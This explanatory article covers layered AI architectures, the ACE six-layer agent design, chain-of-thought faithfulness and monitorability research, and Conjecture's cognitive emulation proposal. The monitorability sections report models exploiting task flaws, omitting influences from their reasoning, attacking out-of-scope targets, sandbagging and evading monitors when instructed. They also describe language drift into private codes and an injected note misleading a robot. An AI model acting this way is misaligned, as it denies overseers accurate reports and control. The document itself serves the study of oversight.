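# Layered architectures for AI systems and their effect on interpretability and control

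## What it means to build an AI system in layers

A layered architecture divides an AI system into separately named parts, each with its own job, and places some parts above others. A typical design has trained models and basic skills at the bottom, reasoning and planning above them, and a part that connects and supervises the rest at the top. Engineers divided machines in this way long before language models existed. Control systems for factories and robots pass commands down a hierarchy and measurements back up, and the upper levels plan over longer periods than the lower ones. Designers who copy this pattern in AI systems also hope it will let people read, test and correct a system one part at a time.

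The word "layer" has several meanings in this field. In a neural network, a layer is a row of artificial neurons that passes numbers to the next row, and designers usually don't assign individual rows their own jobs. An architectural layer is much larger, such as a whole planner, and may contain several complete networks. Other authors use "layer" to mean a level of description. Serb and Prodromakis (2019), in *A system of different layers of abstraction for artificial intelligence*, distinguish five such levels, from moving electrons at the bottom to goals and behaviour at the top, with rows of neurons only at the middle level. All five describe the same machine in different degrees of detail, so no level can be removed while the others are kept. Wu and Bouvry (2023), in *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Protocol for Hierarchical Framework*, propose a seven-layer stack that runs from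 bits and data up to wisdom and belief, and these layers are even less like separate parts.

A layer in the architectural sense is a separately named part of a system, with its own job and a place above or below other parts. A module is a part that people can build, test or replace separately, whether or not it sits in a hierarchy. The interface between two parts defines what may pass between them and in what format, such as a sentence, a list of prices or a row of numbers. Interpretability is how well a person can find out why a system acted as it did and predict what it will do next. Control is the ability to stop, limit or correct the system and get the intended effect. A system can offer one without the other. For example, an emergency stop can work on a machine that nobody understands, and a clear log can explain a payment but arrive too late for anyone to prevent it.

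### Three layers and one request

Three layers are enough to compare most designs. The foundation layer holds the trained models and basic skills that the other layers rely on. The cognitive layer reasons, plans and keeps memory. The integration layer connects the other two to each other, to outside tools and to people. It also applies permissions and checks.

For example, a user might ask an assistant to book a weekend in Lisbon in May for at most 600 euros. The integration layer receives the request, identifies the user and looks up the user's permissions, which in this case let the assistant search freely but pay only after the user confirms. The cognitive layer breaks the request into smaller jobs (choose dates, find a flight, find a hotel, add up the price) and records what it has decided. For each job it uses the foundation layer, where a language model turns "a weekend in May" into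 possible dates and extracts prices from web pages, while a simpler routine fills in search forms. The cognitive layer then selects a flight for 240 euros and a hotel for 310, and sends a request to pay the two sellers 550 euros for the chosen dates. The integration layer checks the total against the limit, shows the booking to the user and releases the payment only if the user approves.

Suppose the user ends up with a booking for the wrong weekend. Checking the payment message narrows the search for the error to part of the assistant. If the message already contained the wrong dates, the fault lies in the planning or in the model's reading of the request. If the message was right but the airline received something else, the fault lies in the connection to the airline.

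Many real assistants don't separate their layers this cleanly. They often use one language model for both lower layers, with one set of instructions for planning and another for reading web pages. The foundation and cognitive layers are then separate calls to the same model, so a developer who swaps the model changes both layers.

Partly for this reason, authors divide systems into layers differently. *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) comes close to the three-way division, with a model, an "orchestration layer" that plans and reasons, and tools. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) similarly calls the part that reasons, plans and manages memory the "orchestrator". In the five-layer scheme of *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026), by contrast, the "cognitive engine" layer holds the models, and a separate orchestration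 layer handles planning. In *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (2026), user requests enter through an orchestration layer, as in the Lisbon example, but that layer also breaks them into sub-tasks.

Layered architectures differ even in which layers they put on top. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) lists seven layers. It puts integration in the upper block, whose layers handle perception and routing but make no decisions, and puts cognition and governance in the lower block. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (2023) has three layers of a different kind: the deployed system, the tooling that monitors its operation, and the supply chain that produces its components. Readers therefore need to check what a "cognitive layer" contains before drawing conclusions from its name.

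### What designers expect to gain

Designers expect four benefits from this division. They can test a part on its own, for instance by giving the date-reading model a thousand phrases and counting errors. They can replace a part, such as a search routine that has grown slow, without changing the others. They can inspect the messages that pass between parts. And they can stop an action at a fixed point before it takes effect, such as the confirmation step in the booking.

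Work on AI design often claims that dividing a system into layers or modules makes it easier to understand and control. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, argue that modules with clear interfaces let people track the flow of information and check each module independently, and provide natural points for safety constraints and monitoring. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) treats the language model as a "cognitive kernel" inside a control loop and separates memory from tooling to build governance into the structure. *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (2025) goes furthest, describing a system of explicit cognitive modules as "transparent from the ground up". The six-layer design in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (2023) relies on transparent communication between layers so that the top layer can correct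 deviations.

Dividing a system into layers does not by itself guarantee these benefits, because each depends on a further condition. A test of one part predicts the behaviour of the whole only if the parts affect each other weakly. A part can be replaced safely only if the neighbouring parts rely on nothing beyond the agreed interface. Reading the messages helps only if they contain the information that determines the result, and a checkpoint protects only if nothing can bypass it. Two older arguments, one about complex systems in general and one about software, explain the first two conditions.

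### Simon's watchmakers and the thermometers

Herbert Simon made the best-known argument for building in stages in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Tempus assembles each watch in one run, and if he puts it down unfinished to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

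Simon set the chance of an interruption at 1% for each part and multiplied three ratios:

- Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, 10 larger, 1 final), and Tempus only one. This counts against Hora by a factor of 111.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, a factor of 20 in Hora's favour.
- Tempus finishes an uninterrupted run with probability 0.99^1000, about 44 in a million by Simon's figure, and Hora with probability 0.99^10, about nine in ten. Tempus therefore needs some 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly.

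The product, 20 × 20,000 / 111, is about 3,600, which Simon gave as roughly 4,000. That figure is too high by a factor of two. In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, his notes for an MIT course on computer systems, Saltzer (1996) credits Nancy Lynch with discovering the error and gives a corrected calculation after Tom Leighton. Let p be the chance of an interruption and T = 1/(1 − p) the average number of tries needed to add one part. Each try requires all the earlier parts to be in place, so the expected number of steps to assemble k parts is S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1), with S(0) = 0, which gives S(k) = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p. With p = 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps per watch and Hora needs 1,174, a ratio of 1,973.

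Simon's slip was to count the work lost per interruption where he needed the work per finished assembly. In effect he charged Hora five steps for every attempt, although nine in ten of Hora's attempts run to the end and take ten. The error hardly matters for the moral of the story, and Simon himself warned against taking the number seriously. The same formula with other values of p tells more about what the parable supports:

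| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus / Hora |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |

Without interruptions, Hora is the slower of the two because joining subassemblies is extra work. He has an advantage only when he is interrupted. The parable doesn't support the claim that a layered system is easier to understand, because nobody in it has to find out why a watch runs slow. Simon used it to explain why evolution would produce hierarchies. Saltzer tells his students that the thesis is that complex systems drift towards hierarchy, which is different from advising people to start with one.

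Simon's argument about understanding rests on a different idea, near-decomposability. He imagined a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly and whose walls between rooms insulate well, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles to its own temperature within a few hours, but the whole building takes days to become uniform. When the rates of heat flow between cubicles, per degree of difference, are arranged in a matrix with each room's cubicles side by side, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and the entries outside them are zero or small. Simon called a system with such a matrix nearly decomposable. In the short run each block behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. Once the rooms have settled, an observer can measure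 one temperature per room and ignore the cubicles.

This is a reason to expect that people can study some systems part by part, but it depends on the numbers outside the blocks being small, and dividing a design into boxes does not make them small. If the planner in the Lisbon example reads only three flight options, the coupling between planner and search routine is narrow. But if it reads the full text of every web page the routine visited, a stray sentence on one of those pages can change the plan, and testing either part separately will miss the problem. Simon also admitted that complex systems may look hierarchical because those that are not hierarchical escape human understanding. Saltzer adds the practical objections that a hierarchy may take more components or rule out a function the system needs, and that the right one can be hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

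### What an interface hides

Ten years after Simon, software engineers took up the question of where to divide a system. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, David Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an index. The program takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design has a module for each step (read, rotate, sort and print) and a master module that runs them in order. Every module depends on how the lines are stored in memory, so changing the storage format means changing all of them. In Parnas's alternative, a single module handles storage and the others use it to retrieve "character c of word w in line r", so a new storage format requires changing only that module.

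Parnas's rule was to start from the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change and to give each module one such decision to hide from the rest. The module's interface should reveal as little as possible about what happens inside. He considered it almost always wrong to begin from a flowchart of the processing steps, which is a problem for AI design, where diagrams often run from perception to planning to action. He also distinguished hierarchy from clean interfaces, which people tend to confuse. A system is hierarchical if the relation "depends on" puts its parts in order, which lets an engineer remove the upper levels and keep a working lower part. Clean interfaces keep design decisions from becoming entangled across modules, and a system can have either property without the other.

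Parnas expected three benefits: faster development by separate groups, easier changes, and the chance to study a system one module at a time. His example strongly supports the claim about easier changes. He based the claim about comprehension on what he called his subjective judgment.

Information hiding can make an AI system harder to inspect, because an interface that hides a part's workings from its neighbours may hide them from an inspector too. If the flight-search skill returns three flights, the planner needs nothing else, but an inspector may well want to know why it returned these three, and whether a cheaper flight is missing because a page failed to load or because a seller paid for a better ranking. Parnas's programmers could read a module's code, whereas someone who opens a trained network finds millions or billions of numbers. Serb and Prodromakis describe a related trade-off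 in hardware and software, where moving more of a system's complexity into lower levels improves energy efficiency but makes the system more opaque. They add that people find it much easier to steer behaviour through meaningful symbols than through electrical spikes.

Designers can ease the tension by giving inspectors a channel that no other part uses, such as a log of what the search skill fetched and discarded. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* assigns this kind of monitoring to the infrastructure at the bottom of its stack. A log of events is fairly reliable evidence. A model's own account of its reasons is weaker because its value depends on faithfulness, which is how well the stated reasons reflect what produced the output.

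### Training all parts at once

Each of Parnas's modules does only its assigned job because programmers write it that way. Trained parts have no such guarantee, and much depends on how the training works. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) defines end-to-end learning as gradient-based learning applied to a possibly complex system as a whole. The developer measures the error of the final output, computes whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in every part would reduce that error, and changes all the numbers slightly to match. The method has worked well on many tasks, including a range of Atari video games with a single architecture.

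End-to-end training, in its pure form, does not require any part of a system to do what its label says. Suppose one part, f, turns an input x into an intermediate message, and another part, g, turns the message into the output g(f(x)). The training error compares g(f(x)) with the right answer and contains no term for the message. If f scrambles its message with a reversible code and g undoes the code, the output and the error stay the same. A message labeled "price of the flight" could therefore contain the price mixed with the hotel's rating without changing the error, provided that both parts are flexible enough to compute the code. f can also do some of the work that the diagram assigns to g. Even a message that contains what its label says may contain other information, a problem called leakage. Reinforcement learning that rewards a whole agent only for its final result leaves the messages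 equally unconstrained.

Developers can add an error term for the message, or train each part separately on its own target. Separate training need not give a worse result. *Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels* (2020) reports a test on toy data in which the first of two modules, trained on a substitute objective, learned the same function as under end-to-end training. The match held on the training data and in the limit of very long training, so it is weak evidence about large systems. Giving a part its own target also does not ensure that people can read its output. Glasmachers argues that end-to-end learning makes poor use of modular designs, and he reports simple experiments in which learning failed completely. Whether joint training performs better, and whether readable parts reduce performance, therefore varies from system to system.

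### Four questions for a layered system

Four questions help determine whether layers make a particular system, such as a robot controller or a team of language-model agents, easier for people to understand or control.

1. Do the parts do what their names say? An ablation, in which researchers remove or replace a part and measure what changes, gives one answer. If the assistant books equally good trips without its "planner", the planning happens somewhere else.

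2. Can a person read the interface? The message has to be in a form that people understand, and it has to include what the next part actually uses.

3. Does intervention work? An intervention changes a value or message at an interface to see or steer what follows. An inspector could change "Lisbon" to "Porto" in the plan and watch the booking. If the flight still goes to Lisbon, perhaps because the booking part also reads the user's original request, then the readable plan was not in charge.

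4. What does the division cost? The price may be accuracy, speed, money or a function that the layers rule out. Hora's 110 extra steps are a small example, and they pay off only for a watchmaker whose phone rings.

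## The Autonomous Cognitive Entity: six layers that exchange messages in plain language

The Autonomous Cognitive Entity (ACE) is a design for an agent whose six layers send each other instructions and reports in ordinary language. David Shapiro and three colleagues at Clemson University set it out in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*. They borrowed stacked layers from the OSI model, a standard description of computer networks, and graded privileges from computer security. Language models do much of the processing, so a person could in principle read the messages between any two layers. ACE is therefore a favourable test of whether layers make an AI system understandable. If people can't follow a system whose layers communicate in English, they are unlikely to follow one whose parts exchange rows of numbers, as in some robots.

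The layers are numbered from the top:

| Layer | Job | What it passes down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Aspirational | Holds the agent's principles and mission, and checks behaviour against them | Missions and moral judgments |
| 2. Global Strategy | Adds knowledge of the agent's surroundings | Strategic documents |
| 3. Agent Model | Tracks the agent's abilities, limits, condition and memories | The strategy, adjusted to what the agent can do |
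| 4. Executive Function | Plans steps, resources and risks | A project roadmap with tasks and measures of success |
| 5. Cognitive Control | Chooses the next task and decides when to switch | One task, with definitions of success and failure |
| 6. Task Prosecution | Acts through software or robot hardware | Actions in the world |

The Aspirational Layer works from a written "constitution" that contains three general principles (reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding), a second source of values such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a mission statement for the particular agent. Shapiro and colleagues prefer a written text to values trained into a model because people can read it and many models can use it. ACE has no separate foundation layer. All six layers contain trained models, and one layer may contain several.

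### Tidying the living room

The paper's main physical example is Jeeves, an imaginary household robot whose mission is to serve its owner's family. The mission ranks below the general principles, so Jeeves should politely decline an order that conflicts with them.

The Aspirational Layer passes this mission to Global Strategy, which combines it with observations of the home. Clutter is building up and the family is reacting badly to it, so Global Strategy makes tidying a goal. The Agent Model adds what the robot can lift and reach, and how much charge it has left. Executive Function turns this into a cleaning routine that specifies which areas to clean first and what a tidy room looks like. Cognitive Control picks cleaning the living room as the next task, and Task Prosecution moves the robot, collects objects and wipes surfaces.

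Suppose a heavy armchair blocks half the floor. Task Prosecution checks the result against the task's definition of success and sends a failure signal to Cognitive Control, which can repeat the task, switch to the kitchen or have the plan revised. Cognitive Control also tracks the ratio of successes to failures, which the paper calls "frustration", and is more likely to try a new approach when the failure rate is high. It reports the failure to Executive Function, which can change the routine.

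The report about the armchair would probably stop there, because ACE sends only significant information to higher layers. The paper gives the example of a moral dilemma over which task to do, and compares it to a person leaving dinner to rescue a kitten from a predator.

### Two claims and no working system

Shapiro and colleagues argue that the layers communicate transparently and that the top layer can monitor and correct the rest, but they test neither claim. They acknowledge that nobody had yet implemented the full model, and both of their worked examples, Jeeves and a character in the video game *The Sims 4*, are thought experiments. They mention experiments on how to word the principles, but give no set-up or results. According to the abstract, industry has tested some of the implementation strategies, but this refers to existing components and is little evidence of how six of them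 behave together.

The paper also lists tests for a future prototype, including games, simulated attacks, mathematical proofs of safety properties and user surveys. The surveys would measure how transparent people find the system, but people can feel well informed by a false explanation. An ablation would be a more direct test. A developer could replace the constitution with a blank page, run the same hundred household tasks again and count how many of the robot's choices change. If almost none do, the top layer contributes little on ordinary days. The prototype would also show how much delay and expense the layers add. A new goal has to pass through five messages before Jeeves moves, and the paper doesn't estimate either.

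Ivliev proposed a similar four-layer design in 2025, the Comprehensible Configurable Adaptive Cognitive Structure (CCACS), also without testing it. Ivliev later agreed with a commenter that it was a high-level, abstract vision.

### Why a readable reason may be the wrong one

If Executive Function writes, "Clean the living room first, because guests arrive at six," and Cognitive Control receives nothing else, a reader of the message knows exactly what instruction Cognitive Control has to work with. This is a real advantage of a plain-language interface. The reader can be less certain that the stated reason is the actual one, because the model could have written the same sentence for a different reason. It may have put the living room first merely because that room came first in a list, and then added the guests as a plausible justification.

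Nobody has measured how faithful ACE's messages are, but researchers have studied something similar, the chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought by rewarding correct final answers.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint pointing to one option. The hints included a remark by the user or a professor favouring that option, an answer key in the question's metadata, a piece of grading code that seemed to have leaked, and a small black square beside the right answer in each of several worked examples. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably affected it, and the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.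 Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions, once plain and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. So the low figures for the first two models don't hold for reasoning models in general.

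In a secondary result that matters more for ACE than the averages, Young's keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. Keyword searches are imprecise, but the gap is large. A message from one ACE layer to the next is more like an answer than a chain of thought, because it contains what the model passes on after it has finished reasoning. A person who reads only the messages may therefore miss influences that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

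The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post, describes a re-run with thirty models that used an automated research system from Redwood Research. The re-run did not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than in the original experiment, and its reasoning appeared far more faithful. Much of the difference in faithfulness may come from the judge, the language model that decides whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. An older judge, Claude 3 Opus, came close to the published figure, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found much more acknowledgment in the same texts. Nobody has verified labels that would show which judge is right.

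The re-run also found that all thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because models sometimes solve a question on a second try without help, and removing those questions shrank it to 19 points. This is mildly good news for overseers, who most need to see an influence when it leads to a wrong answer. The results for OpenAI's newest GPT-5.6 models were less encouraging. They often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, although OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of their reasoning.

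*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for the hint's wording can mislead because a text may mention a hint that played no part in the reasoning. For example, a professor's remark might lead a model to re-examine an option and find a sound argument for it. The written argument would then be part of what produced the answer, even though it omits the remark that prompted it. Hint tests are better at finding omissions than at showing that the remaining text is false.

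### What a monitor can do with incomplete text

An overseer may need only enough of the reasoning to detect particular kinds of behaviour. Researchers use the word monitorability for how well a monitor, usually another language model, can detect such behaviour from what it can see. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring two ingredients separately. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that even readable and faithful reasoning is useful only if a monitor can detect dangerous behaviour with it.

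*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case for relying on imperfect text. The team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They accept that chains of thought are incomplete but give two reasons why monitors can still use them.

One reason is that models need to write out long reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, neural networks in which information moves from earlier rows of neurons to later ones each time the model produces a piece of text. Information can return from a later row to an earlier one only through the text the model has already written. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. People can read this memory by default because models learn from human writing. The argument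 covers only tasks too hard to finish without writing, and even then some of the relevant reasoning may stay out of the text.

The other reason is that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. In several experiments, they wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their task. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that monitors with access to such text can catch more misbehaviour than monitors that see only the actions. They also note that outcome-based training rewards only the answer, so the chain of thought may contain an intention that a model has learned to keep out of its answers. This is another reason to expect the messages between ACE layers to reveal less than the reasoning behind them.

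OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a more recent example, in which the UK AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated cybersecurity tasks. In some runs Astra attacked targets outside the assigned scope. In a set of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce such attacks, its chain of thought discussed the scope every time, though an observer who saw only the actions might have concluded that it had misread its instructions. Astra often asked the user for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which in some cases its reasoning had identified as automated. The reasoning also frequently raised the possibility that the whole environment was simulated, and the Institute couldn't tell how far this affected Astra's actions. Still, the chain of thought gave the investigators evidence about whether Astra had misunderstood the limit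 or disregarded it.

### How training can change the language

Language models write readable text because they were trained on human language, and later training can weaken this tendency. Suppose a developer trains the Executive Function and Cognitive Control layers of an ACE-like agent together and rewards both for tidy rooms. At first Executive Function writes normal English, such as "Start with the kitchen, then do the hall." Some shorter or odder messages will happen to work equally well, and training strengthens whatever precedes a reward. Over thousands of rounds, "kitchen kitchen hall" might come to mean that the battery is low and the robot should skip the corners. Cognitive Control learns to respond correctly to this private code, so the rooms stay tidy and the reward doesn't fall, but a person reading the message would misunderstand it because the words look familiar.

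Researchers call this language drift, and it has the same cause as the scrambled message in end-to-end training. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that language models trained on outcomes can drift away from legible English, and they warn that the effect may grow as developers use more computing power for this kind of training. Developers can penalise text to which the original model would have assigned a low probability. This keeps the sentences looking normal, but a normal sentence can still acquire a second meaning. ACE does not call for training the layers together, so a version made from unmodified language models would avoid this source of drift. Training the whole stack later to improve its results would bring the drift back.

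If developers directly reward readable reasoning, a model may learn to produce innocent-looking text without changing its behaviour. Korbak and colleagues therefore urge developers to watch how training decisions affect monitorability, though they accept that supervising the reasoning may sometimes be worth a loss of monitorability.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported such a loss in its own flagship, GPT-6 Astra. According to the *Safety overview* (2026) published with its release, Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had more control over the content of its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI cautioned that these findings came largely from tests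 in which it told the model to evade, and noted that in other tests Astra violated security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be confined mostly to tasks that need little written reasoning.

However, models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. With written reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can handle this way, measured by the time a skilled person would need, may have increased about tenfold. This weakens the argument from necessity, because a model that can finish a task without written reasoning doesn't need to write out its steps. In the system card, OpenAI writes that after a few more declines of this kind, it would be much less confident that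 current methods could detect many forms of misbehaviour.

It is unclear why Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or punish the chain of thought itself. Some outside experts worried about the model's architecture. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of neurons several times, so the model can take more steps before it writes anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), these critics worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read the reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture did not cause the increase in control.

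A new architecture does not necessarily make reasoning harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with a variant that refines many words at once instead of writing them one after another. In one type of test, the researchers changed the input, confirmed that the model's behaviour also changed, and checked whether a monitor could infer the corresponding change in reasoning. The two models were similarly monitorable, even though the variant wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually give a monitor less information.

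Based on these results, a builder of ACE could log each layer's chain of thought alongside its official message. This would give an inspector a better chance of noticing an undeclared influence, provided that nobody trains the models to make the log look good. The builder would have to measure monitorability again after every change of model, because the new model's log may be much less informative.

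### What the top layer can see

Jeeves could clear the living room floor and throw away a child's drawing, mistaking it for waste paper. Because Executive Function defined success as a clear floor, Task Prosecution would send a success signal, and Cognitive Control would move on to the kitchen. No message would mention the drawing, so the Aspirational Layer, which is meant to protect the family's interests, would receive no sign that anything needed correcting.

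Shapiro and colleagues describe what the top layer can see in two ways that don't fit together well. When they discuss inputs and outputs, they say it receives information only from the other layers, through read-only channels that Global Strategy provides, and that lower layers send up only what is significant. In their conclusion, they say it has read access to all layers.

Under the first arrangement, the top layer relies on the parts it supervises to judge which reports are significant, and a layer that makes a mistake often fails to recognise it. Global Strategy is another weak point because every report passes through it, including any report about its own errors. This arrangement is useful for settling dilemmas that the lower layers recognise and refer upwards, but it falls well short of monitoring.

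Full read access removes the filter, so the Aspirational Layer could compare the roadmap with the tasks and detect, for instance, that Cognitive Control had skipped a step. It would have far more text to read, but that text would still consist of descriptions. In the case of the drawing, the descriptions all agree with one another but don't match the room. To find the error, the top layer needs evidence that doesn't come from the layers it is checking, such as a camera image of the bin. ACE gives environmental information to Global Strategy and Cognitive Control but has the Aspirational Layer look only at the system itself. By comparison, the monitor that OpenAI uses for Astra receives the inputs, the chain of thought, the actions and what the tools returned. OpenAI considers actions alone insufficient for subtle cases, because an honest mistake and deliberate underperformance can look identical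 from outside.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the top layer intervenes. Its diagram of control lets the Aspirational Layer change any other layer, but its description of outputs has that layer sending messages only to Global Strategy. If the second version holds, a correction has to pass through four intermediate layers, each of which reinterprets it, before it reaches the robot's arm. Executive Function can write checkpoints into a roadmap, but there is no fixed gate like the payment step in the Lisbon booking, so Jeeves could empty the bin before the order to stop arrived.

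### Six layers on one model

The cheapest way to build ACE would be to run all six layers on the same language model, with different instructions for each. The top layer could still be useful, because a model often catches its own slips when asked to check a text in a different role. It may well notice a miscounted room or a forgotten step. Mistakes that come from the model's training are harder to catch, because all the layers share that training. If the bottom layer throws away a crumpled drawing because the model doesn't recognise it as worth keeping, the top layer may look at a picture of the bin and approve for the same reason.

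Suppose the lower layers make a harmful mistake in 10% of tasks and the top layer misses 10% of those mistakes. If the misses are independent of what caused the mistakes, 1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If instead half of the mistakes come from a blind spot that the layers share, the top layer misses all of that half and 10% of the rest. The rate then rises to 10% × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%, more than five times as high with the same architecture.

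An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Suppose a visitor leaves a note on the table with instructions for the robot. If the lower layers quote the note in their reports, it reaches every layer, and wording that misleads the model in one layer has a good chance of misleading it in the next. The weakness also matters if training gave the model an unintended goal, because the overseer would share the goal it is supposed to detect.

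Shapiro and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They recommend that the Aspirational Layer eventually use several models to reach its judgments, to protect against bias and unintended goals. They don't extend the advice to the other layers or test how well it works. In the example above, suppose that three models vote in the Aspirational Layer and each independently overlooks 10% of mistakes. A majority then overlooks 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.8% of them, and only 0.28% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If all three have the blind spot that causes half of the mistakes, 10% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.028), or about 5.1%, of tasks go wrong unnoticed. The builder then pays for three models that catch only about one in fifteen of the mistakes a single model with that blind spot would miss.

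## Cognitive emulation and open agency: the dispute over building general AI from separate parts

ACE gives each layer a job but sets no limit on the models that do the jobs. Two proposals from AI safety research go further, dividing the work to get the benefits of very capable AI without relying on a single system that nobody understands. Conjecture, an AI company, wants to build such AI from small steps that resemble human reasoning. Eric Drexler, who wrote his proposal at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accepts powerful models but would never let one of them plan, judge and act alone. Neither proposal has led to a complete working system, so the dispute over them rests mostly on argument, and most of the arguments apply to any layered design.

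### Conjecture: human-like steps, with the black boxes marked

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (CoEm, 2023) proposes building systems whose abilities people can predict and bound, and leaves full alignment with human values for later. Its standard is that a system should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A program would meet this standard if an observer could trace its choice of a move to the fact that the move wins a knight, but a network that only gave the move a score of 0.73 would not, even if it played better.

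Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows why. This covers most of modern machine learning and, the company concedes, much of human intuition. Under its proposal, developers would train language models for narrow, predictable tasks, use them sparingly, and keep a record of every place where Magic remains. This record follows the example of the programming language Rust, which rules out unsafe memory accesses except in sections that a programmer has marked "unsafe", so someone looking for a memory fault knows where to start. Conjecture calls a part "leaky" if unaccounted-for behaviour happens in the background, a broader meaning than information leaking across an interface.

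A cognitive emulation (CoEm) reproduces reasoning, not neurons, and is supposed to be understandable in its own right. A copy of a person's brain would be as opaque as the original, so people would have to trust the copying process.

A cognitive emulation (CoEm) is meant to have only abilities within the human range. Laws and institutions rely on limits to what people can do, and Conjecture argues that they would keep working for AI with the same limits. As a test, it proposes that a developer should be able to replace the people in any system with CoEms without drastically changing how the system behaves. Conjecture also expects that developers can largely leave out emotions, values and desires while keeping the ability to work on many different tasks. It gives no evidence that this separation is possible, though much of the proposal depends on it.

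Roman Leventov, a critic of both proposals, objected that humans are a poor standard because they are hard to interpret, hard to persuade and easy to manipulate. Another commenter replied that developers could read and edit every number in a CoEm, wipe its memory and run it through the same test thousands of times, none of which an employer can do with an employee. This is a good argument about control but a weaker one about understanding, because developers already have the same access to the numbers in an ordinary neural network and still can't explain most of what it does.

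Conjecture withheld most technical details because it feared they would help competitors race towards more powerful AI. By late 2024 it had built Tactics, a platform for running small programs that call language models, and CTAC, a language for writing them, which it described as an early proof of concept. Emulating human cognition was the last of five phases in its plans, and the company put off explaining how it would do this.

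One of its inspirations was Voyager, which uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft by writing short programs called skills. Later skills can reuse earlier ones, and people can read them all. In one run, some skills had sensible names such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", but others had names such as "mineFiveCoalOresV2", which suggests that the system was accumulating near-duplicates where a programmer would have written one general skill. Conjecture treated this as a warning that a collection of readable pieces can grow into something nobody can follow.

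The method is also slow. Conjecture compares it to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took a lot of specialised human work, and mainstream AI to AlphaZero, which was simpler in some ways and much stronger. When a commenter pointed out that developers often give up legibility to gain capability, Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, replied that this was a political choice to be settled by governance. So even if the engineering succeeds, the plan depends on other companies accepting a slower route or governments imposing one.

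### Drexler: separate roles for proposing, judging and acting

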